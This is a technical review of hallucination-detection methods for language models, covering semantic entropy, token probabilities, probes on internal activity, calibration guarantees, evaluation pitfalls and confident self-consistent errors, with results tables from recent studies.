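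No method was best on every kind of text, and none did well on summaries. P(True) beat semantic entropy in every column, reversing the 2024 result. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive. The comparison also put semantic entropy at a greater disadvantage than the original test did, because Li, Fang and colleagues took only five samples and many of their tasks call for long outputs, where two answers can agree on some points and differ on others.

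Methods that sample several answers always take more computation than those that use a single answer, but on ordinary questions they were often no better at detecting errors. Token probability is therefore a sensible first choice where a company discloses it. Some classifiers that use a model's internal activity did better than any method in the table, though others did worse.

### When all the samples agree

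In *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how often semantic entropy fails because the sampled answers agree. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) on seven benchmarks, usually with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers to a question fall into one group. Among the questions the models got wrong, the share for which this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

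Some of this agreement came from the way the team grouped answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of testing for entailment. This method can put two answers that differ in one digit in the same group. For GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75. That improvement was possible only because the answers still differed slightly, so a stricter test of meaning might have caught some of these errors.

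Token probabilities often still helped detect errors when all ten answers fell into one group. The team's token measure, TopK, adds a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the most likely tokens at each position to a measure of how much the average log-probability varied between the ten answers. On six of the seven benchmarks, the median TopK score in single-group cases was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the benchmark, between 21% and 56% of these consistent wrong answers also had high token probabilities, with TopK scores below that of the median right answer.

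Since the two signals fail in different cases, the team also tested ways to combine them. CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies the token uncertainty of one answer by how much that answer differs in meaning, on average, from the samples. It needs no training examples, but it still gives a score of zero if the samples are all identical. "Stacked" is a classifier trained on both kinds of signal, using questions where the model's answers were labeled right or wrong. The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4, leaving out a benchmark with only 30 questions.

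| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
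| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Across all four models, the best version of Stacked was within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons, including 11 where it led or tied for the lead. This makes it a reasonable default for someone with labelled examples from their own task, but it isn't reliably the best, as the financial summaries show. The figures somewhat overstate its performance because the team chose the strongest of three Stacked versions separately for each comparison. Most benchmarks also had 200 questions or fewer, and the differences between the top methods were usually too small to rule out chance.

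The results also depend on settings that users may not control. GPT-5.4 gave the probability of only one token at each position, so one of TopK's two parts could not be used. On the finance and law questions, TopK's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.72 when it had access to three candidate tokens instead of one. More randomness in sampling helped Stacked on questions that combine several facts, but lowered AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46 on the ambiguous questions.

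### How scoring can flatter a detector

To test a detector, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong, and many have used a program called ROUGE for this. A common version, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital city of France is Paris", only one of the answer's seven words matches. The score is 0.25, so researchers using that cutoff would count a correct answer as wrong.

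*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 200 answers, which were chosen to include cases where ROUGE-L disagreed with a language model acting as judge. ROUGE-L and the language model each caught 96% of the errors, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the language model. Because the answers were chosen this way, these percentages don't describe how either method performs on ordinary answers.

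The detectors' measured performance depended on the choice of judge. On one set of questions, the AUROC of a score based on token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when a language model replaced ROUGE-L as the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the higher score the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.836 to 0.729.

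ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector scored against it can appear to find errors when it is mostly responding to length. In one experiment, researchers repeated the sentences in a model's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Answer length also helps detect errors, since the wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer, even when a language model judged which answers were wrong. The average length of a model's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for the Llama model and 0.71 for the Mistral model, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy in the same setting. A complex detector adds little if it can't clearly outperform a word count, but length may stop being useful once a developer tells the model to keep every answer short.

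### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues use a proof to explain why semantic entropy works when a question has exactly one right answer. If entropy is high, no answer has much probability, including the right one. If entropy is low, the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which is usually right if the model is accurate enough on average. The low-entropy part of the proof depends on confident errors being rare, so it doesn't help when one occurs.

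Both parts fail when a question has several right answers, as in the *Frozen* example. If a model is asked to name a component of the fire triangle and answers heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, its semantic entropy is 1.1, higher than in the 7–2–1 split. On two sets of such questions, the detection methods in the study performed close to chance.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separated this problem from ambiguous wording by writing 539 questions in three versions. The first has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out needed details, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The researchers tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. A method scores 0 if it orders answers at random and 1 if it puts all the errors first.

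| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every method did worse in both harder settings. Questions with several right answers made the models look too uncertain, which caused false alarms. Ambiguous wording made them look too certain, so the methods missed cases where a model had settled on one reading without asking. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

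### From a score to a decision

A score only becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold. Above it, a system might withhold the answer, search for evidence or send the answer to a person for review. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its developer can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Error rate among the rest |
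|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Strict | 45 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 6.6% |
| Loose | 135 of 900 | 65 of 100 | 4.4% |

A reviewer reads 85 flagged answers with the strict threshold, nearly half of them wrong, and 200 with the loose one, about a third of them wrong. Alarms are also less likely to be right when the model is more accurate, even if the detector's AUROC stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the strict threshold still caught 40% of errors and flagged 5% of right answers, only eight of the 57 flagged answers would be wrong.

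Farquhar and colleagues evaluate this kind of selective answering directly by dropping the questions with the highest scores and measuring accuracy on the rest, at many cut-offs. This measure is closer than AUROC to what users would experience, but it also depends on the model's accuracy, so a detector can look better simply because researchers paired it with a better model.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no one would use. Pawar and colleagues therefore also counted how many errors each method caught when it could flag no more than a fixed share of right answers, from 1% to 15%. On the ambiguous questions, TopK caught the most errors at the lowest limits and CoCoA caught the most at higher ones. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% would give reviewers more right answers to check. It led to many more errors being caught on the cheques but hardly any more on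 the financial summaries.

The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. If checking an answer takes two minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2/60, or about 3%. A semantic entropy of 0.80 isn't a probability, so to convert it into one, the developer needs to know what fraction of past answers with similar scores were wrong.

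### What a statistical guarantee covers

Statistical methods can limit how often a detector flags right answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, first collect questions that a model answers correctly, called a calibration set, and compute an uncertainty score for each. A new question then gets a conformal p-value:

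p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The model would then appear unusually uncertain about the new question compared with questions it gets right.

The method applies this to four scores, including semantic entropy. Each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limit for each has to be stricter. To keep false alarms at or below 10%, the method sorts the four p-values from lowest to highest and compares them, in order, with limits of about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. It flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit. For example, it would flag a question with p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.40, because the second is below its limit even though the first is above its own.

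If the calibration set is large enough and new questions resemble those in it, the false alarm rate will very probably stay within 10%. But this doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch many errors or that unflagged answers are right. A program that flagged one question in ten at random would also keep false alarms at 10%, but it would catch only a tenth of the errors. And if a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, its scores look like those of the calibration questions, so the method doesn't flag the answer.

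In tests with four open models and a false alarm rate of 10%, the combined method caught 57% to 71% of errors on questions from conversations and 82% to 91% on trivia. It always caught nearly as many errors as the best of the four scores, whereas the worst score sometimes caught fewer than a third. However, the usual calibration set of 1,000 questions was smaller than the theory requires, so the researchers adjusted the limits until the false alarm rate was 10%. The results therefore show how well the method worked in practice but don't test the guarantee.

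The labelling of the questions probably made detection easier. The model counted as right on a question only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers passed the ROUGE-L check. A question with 15 right answers and five wrong ones therefore counted as a hallucination, and the four scores measure this kind of disagreement among samples. The limit on false alarms also doesn't apply to those 15 right answers, because it covers only questions that the model almost always gets right.

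## Detecting errors from a model's internal activity

A language model computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, at each layer for every token it reads or writes. Researchers call each list a hidden state, and the one from the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states or other internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. The model produces this activity anyway, so a trained probe can check an answer with almost no extra computation.

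### How a probe is built

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, built probes for five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model about 1,000 questions from each of seven sets, on subjects such as trivia, science and common sense. Another language model labelled free-text answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers recorded the model's activity at a chosen place, such as the last layer at the last token of the answer. They trained each probe, a classifier, on 80% of the labelled answers and tested it on the other 20%.

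The standard classifier is linear:

P(right) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state, rescaled so that each has the same average and spread over the training answers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that right answers get high probabilities and wrong answers get low ones. For example, if the hidden state had only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, with weights 1.2 and −0.8, and b were 0.5, the sum would be 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the probability would be 79%.

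Srey and colleagues trace the approach partly to Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues reported that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens, so a probe's accuracy depends on which tokens it reads. The same year, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states alone. These probes avoid the extra computation of sampling but were somewhat less accurate than the full method. Like semantic entropy, they aren't designed to catch errors that a model repeats every time.

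Results like these led to the claim that models represent more about correctness than their stated confidence reflects. A probe that beats a model's stated confidence shows that the activity contains useful information, but not that the model can use it, because the probe was trained on hundreds of answers marked right or wrong and the model wasn't. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, however, one probe did no better than P(True).

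### Which choices matter

Earlier studies had often changed several parts of the method at once, so Srey and colleagues varied them separately. They compared 19 kinds of probe input. On new questions from the same set, probes that read hidden states directly averaged an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83 across the five models. Probes that read attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, did about as well. Probes that read more elaborate summaries of the activity usually did worse.

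The ranking changed when the training and test questions came from different sets. The table gives AUROC for one model, Qwen3-8B. The "same format" column covers cases such as training on trivia and testing on science questions with short answers. In the last column, the format changed too, for example from short answers to multiple choice.

| What the probe reads | New set, same format | New set, different format |
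|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal variance combines the entropy of the token probabilities with two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. Because it contains only three numbers, a probe trained on it is less able to learn the peculiarities of one format than a probe trained on full hidden states. In another model, Gemma 3 12B, simple summaries were also more robust than hidden states, but the individual methods ranked quite differently.

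Srey and colleagues found that more powerful classifiers helped when the input was weak but made little difference when the input was hidden states, and that they generally did worse than simpler ones on new kinds of question. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes were significantly better than linear ones. Both results may hold, because that paper scores individual tokens, while Srey and colleagues give each answer a single score.

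Probes don't need much training data, since most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. The quality of the labels matters more. On science questions, labels based on word overlap with the reference answer agreed with a human only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from a language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels did best. When models had to write one sentence of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions, their errors were usually harder to detect, although their accuracy didn't fall.

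A probe's output can be badly calibrated, even though it looks like a probability. On familiar question sets, the expected calibration error was 0.22 for probes that read the last hidden state and 0.15 for internal variance.

The hardest test used long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects, which the researchers split into separate claims. A probe trained on 256 claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same collection, but averaged 0.62 on eight other collections. The best probe trained only on the short question sets averaged 0.69 on those eight collections. The entropy of the token probabilities, which requires no training, averaged 0.68.

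### Invented names and facts in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false details, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details by scoring every token as the model writes it. The researchers counted these inventions as hallucinations whether or not the model sounded confident.

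To get labels, the researchers prompted models for long, detailed answers about topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name or date and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated the last two categories as hallucinations. A human who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

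The probe applies the linear formula to the model's activity at each token, in a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and gives the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score of any token in it. Training first scored each token separately, then gradually shifted to using this highest score, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. Penalizing the probe for giving "born" a low score would train it to flag correct words.

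A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small adjustments to the model's layers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems. The probes were not trained on either.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe (AUROC) | Errors the LoRA probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
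| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers. On trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. The probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while semantic entropy needs none, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the model's internal activity.

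Even the LoRA probe misses many errors in a long answer. If a text contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, a probe with a 10% false alarm rate would flag about 14 of the invented ones, miss the other six, and wrongly flag eight of the real ones. The method can also miss false claims about real things, such as a statement that one real scientist taught another, because neither name is invented.

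The researchers also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made a larger share of its answers correct, but any setting that meaningfully reduced hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

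Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. But when tested on long answers, probes trained on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Developers who want to detect errors in long answers therefore still need to label long texts, even though this is more expensive than labelling trivia answers.

Probes transferred better between models. Obeso and colleagues had each of five open models read text that another had written, and ran the reading model's probe on it. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the reading model's own text. The reading model has no access to any uncertainty in the writing model's hidden states, so the probe must rely largely on signs in the text and on information in the reading model. This transfer makes the probes more widely useful, but it weakens the case that they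 work by detecting information about errors that only the writing model has.

### Using an open model to check a closed one

Only the developers of the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can run probes on them, because they don't release the hidden states. Everyone else has to pass the finished text through an open model and probe that model instead, which takes extra computation.

Srey and colleagues tested this with open models as both writer and reader. On claims written by Qwen3-8B, a combination of three probes averaged an AUROC of 0.69 with the smaller Qwen3-4B as the reader, slightly above the 0.67 from Qwen3-8B's own activity. With Gemma 3 12B as the reader, the average fell to 0.62, and one of the individual probes did worse than chance, at 0.44. A reader therefore needs to be tested on each model it is meant to check.

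A leading closed model's text may also contain facts that the open model hasn't learned. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the model reading the text hadn't learned enough to recognise true but obscure details. Neither study tested text from a closed model.

### How much looking inside adds

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places where a detector can look for uncertainty: the updates that each part of the model makes to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities and the meanings of the answers. The model computes each of these from the one before, so each step can lose information but can't add any. For example, doubling every number in the last hidden state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because the model normalizes the numbers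 before computing the probabilities. A detector that uses only the probabilities therefore can't recover the original size of those numbers.

To test whether the lost information helps to predict errors, Liang and colleagues trained similar classifiers at all four places for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The classifier for meanings used the model's answer and 20 more samples. Each classifier further inside the model used the same information plus information from its own place. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. PopQA is a set of questions about people and things of varying fame.

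| Information available | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| Plus updates from each part | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

Using the model's internal activity improved error detection, but only by 0.007 to 0.025 on average. The largest gain from hidden states for any one model, compared with using meanings alone, was 0.043. This suggests that labelled training data explain part of the large lead that probes have over semantic entropy in other studies. The question remains open for long answers, where comparing the meanings of samples is much harder. Reading a hidden state once also takes far less computation than generating 20 more answers, even if the two contain similar information.

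Hidden states helped most in detecting confident errors. When Liang and colleagues removed the questions with the lowest token probabilities, the advantage of using hidden states grew on TriviaQA and PopQA. But all four classifiers scored lower on the remaining questions, perhaps partly because the measure used here, the area under the precision-recall curve, tends to drop when errors become rarer.

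### Circuits for familiar names

Probes show that a model's internal activity correlates with its errors, but not which activity causes it to answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the cause in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the names in between.

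They then used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one recognisable meaning. To find features that respond to familiarity, they took each feature and subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Some features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One responded to the song title "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

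To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the hidden state h directly:

new h = h + α × d

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often and invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. As a control, the team repeated the experiment with ten random features. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights also made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state itself, and the effects were weaker in two bigger models.

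Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this reply, so Claude answers. Claude declines to answer about Michael Batkin because the unfamiliar name doesn't activate those features. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

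The circuit can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person, that recognition can switch off the refusal, and Claude then produces a plausible guess. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline instead. Familiarity can mislead people too, but the evidence from Claude is about whether it answers and doesn't show whether it experiences confidence.

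Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The circuit explains one way a refusal can fail, but not errors in arithmetic or reasoning. A detector built on it would measure familiarity with the name, not knowledge of the particular fact.

### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe can score well without detecting truth. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions about capital cities right, but only 30 of 100 about minor athletes. A probe that responded only to the subject would give every answer about a capital a high score and every answer about an athlete a low one. Its AUROC would be (90 × 70 + 3,000/2) / 9,600, or 0.81, about the same as the probes in Srey and colleagues' tests on familiar question sets. Within either subject, it would be no better than chance. A probe that responded to difficulty, answer length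 or unusual style could mislead researchers in the same way. The subject-based probe might still be useful for deciding which answers to check, but it would miss any error on a subject where the model usually does well.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. They distinguish two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, since the two names often appear together.

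To separate errors associated with the name of the person in the prompt from other errors, researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated with the name. Detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. When trained to decline questions, the model learned to decline only 33% of those behind the associated errors, compared with 82% of those behind the others.

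This difficulty comes partly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors that resemble right answers in how much they depend on the name. But they also changed the hidden states directly, at the name and at the end of the prompt, and found that the model produces associated errors and right answers in similar ways. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 29% on the most-viewed. A detector tested mainly on obscure names will therefore look better than it is on the subjects people ask about most.

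The most common control is to test a probe on new material. The sharp drops that Srey and colleagues found between formats suggest that probes on hidden states learn much that is specific to their training questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examined more than 2,000 probes on four model families and found that, with every probing method tested, true and false statements became harder to separate the less they resembled the models' training text. If the probes had found a general signal of truth, a change in wording shouldn't have mattered so much.

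In the mathematics result from Obeso and colleagues, however, a probe trained to find invented names also detected wrong solutions that contain no names. Obscurity can't easily explain this, but solution length might. Each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it, so a longer solution has more chances to get a high score, and models often write more on problems they get wrong. Comparing right and wrong solutions of equal length would test this.

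A stricter control would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that a probe that has learned only subject and difficulty can't separate them. But this isn't possible when the model never gets the question right, such as when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

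## Confident errors that detectors miss

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't expose the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors weaken detectors. They took wrong answers from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and asked each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all the new answers meant the same as the first. They then tested detectors on two groups of answers, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which every error varied. The table gives AUROC, averaged here over the four models and two sets of questions.

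| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors. It is zero whenever all the answers agree, so it can never be higher for these errors than for right answers. The drop in the probes' performance is more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require it.

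Across the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the same question was repeated, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors, which are the hardest to detect, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Selecting errors by token probability leads to a similar result. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers that two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with AUROCs of just 0.54 and 0.52 for the two models. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

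### Missing facts, false beliefs and misapplied knowledge

A model can be consistently wrong because it never learned the fact, learned a falsehood, or learned the fact but fails to apply it. A model that never learned a fact often gives varying answers, but it may instead repeat one guess, such as calling an unfamiliar composer French every time because he has a French name. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 500 questions that have no known answer, and the models often invented the same answer repeatedly with high confidence. The best detectors of each kind, including other language models acting as judges, scored between 0.48 and 0.59.

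Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted errors by cause, using repeated answers and separate tests of the model's knowledge. They added a fourth cause, unstable reasoning, in which small changes lead the model to a different answer.

| Cause | Trivia | School mathematics | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 37% | 21% | 24% |
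| Misapplied knowledge | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable reasoning | 2% | 20% | 10% |

The sorting rules differed between question sets, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, a detector that does well on trivia has mostly been tested on errors caused by false beliefs and missing facts. It may do much worse when the model has the information but misuses it.

### Certain errors about known facts

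*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) isolates errors that models make with certainty even though they know the correct answer. It counts any answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination, and measures certainty separately.

Researchers tested what a model knows by showing it three solved examples and asking each question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the reference. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew roughly two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and roughly a third of the answers in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models got most of the other questions wrong on all six attempts. This test can't distinguish a missing fact from a false belief, since both give zero correct answers out of six.

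The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate, some were written in the style of a hesitant user, and some contained a story, full of typing errors, about students who only needed half marks. With these prompts, between 4% and 6% of the answers to the known TriviaQA questions were wrong, as were between 7% and 14% of those to the known questions from Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

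One check on the sorting was to shift the models' hidden states from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This can only help if the model has the relevant knowledge stored. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts classed as known and 5% to 7% of those on facts classed as unknown. The difference supports the six-answer test, although the corrections on unknown facts suggest that the test misses some knowledge.

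Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they looked for the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts fell on the certain side of the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Ordinary prompts led models to answer only about 4% to 11% of the questions they knew incorrectly, so these figures imply that models make high-certainty errors on somewhere between 0.3% and 5% of the questions they know.

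The cut-off for a "certain" error also varies by model. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of its chat version's errors had a probability of at least 90%. An error that counts as certain for the base model may therefore be one that few people would call certain.

The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more than chance would explain. On Natural Questions, those identified by first-token probability overlapped by 26% to 41% between pairs of prompts, compared with 5% to 14% for randomly chosen errors.

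Methods meant to prevent hallucinations did badly on these confident errors. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer prevented the smallest share. Methods that abstain when the model seems uncertain prevented the next smallest share, despite good results on errors in general, which was predictable because the researchers had picked errors where the model was certain. Probes did better, and they did almost as well on confident errors as on ordinary ones. A probe trained on extra examples of confident errors did best, but it beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

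### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models can combine facts they have learned. Each of the 2,925 questions in their Scientist QA test names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a detail that rules one out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the last detail is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize.

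| Model | Reasoning | Wrong on the combined question | Wrong when both facts were right | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 12% | 8% | 58% |
| | High | 10% | 6% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 24% | 19% | 61% |
| | High | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37% | 34% | 55% |
| | On | 11% | 6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2% | 2% | 78% |
| | High | 3% | 3% | 80% |

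The separate questions are weaker evidence of knowledge than six matching answers, because each needs only a yes or a no and guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Gemini also helped to write the test, so its lead over the other models may not mean much. But when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong and most got everything right. The models could compare the candidates when given the facts, but failed when they had to recall the facts and apply them at the same time.

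Not all of these were confident errors. GPT-5.2 with low reasoning stated 91% confidence on average when right and 84% when wrong. DeepSeek without reasoning stated 85% in both cases, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini averaged 97% when right and 76% when wrong.

Hu and colleagues suspect that a strong association overrides the deciding detail. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Tong and colleagues found more direct evidence by training three small models further on facts about invented people. The more often a fact about one person appeared in the training data, the more that fact later pushed the model towards choosing that person. The effect was ten times as strong in one model as in another.

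The same failure occurs on questions that require no obscure facts. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models advise walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

### Why 0.987 isn't a like-for-like result

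Hu and colleagues also tested detectors on the Scientist QA answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last row of the table is from Tong and colleagues, who used the same model.

| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, known facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty methods | 0.53–0.58 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Three methods that read internal activity | 0.57–0.66 | 0.57–0.73 |
| Evidence check, one-sided | 0.81 | 0.72 |
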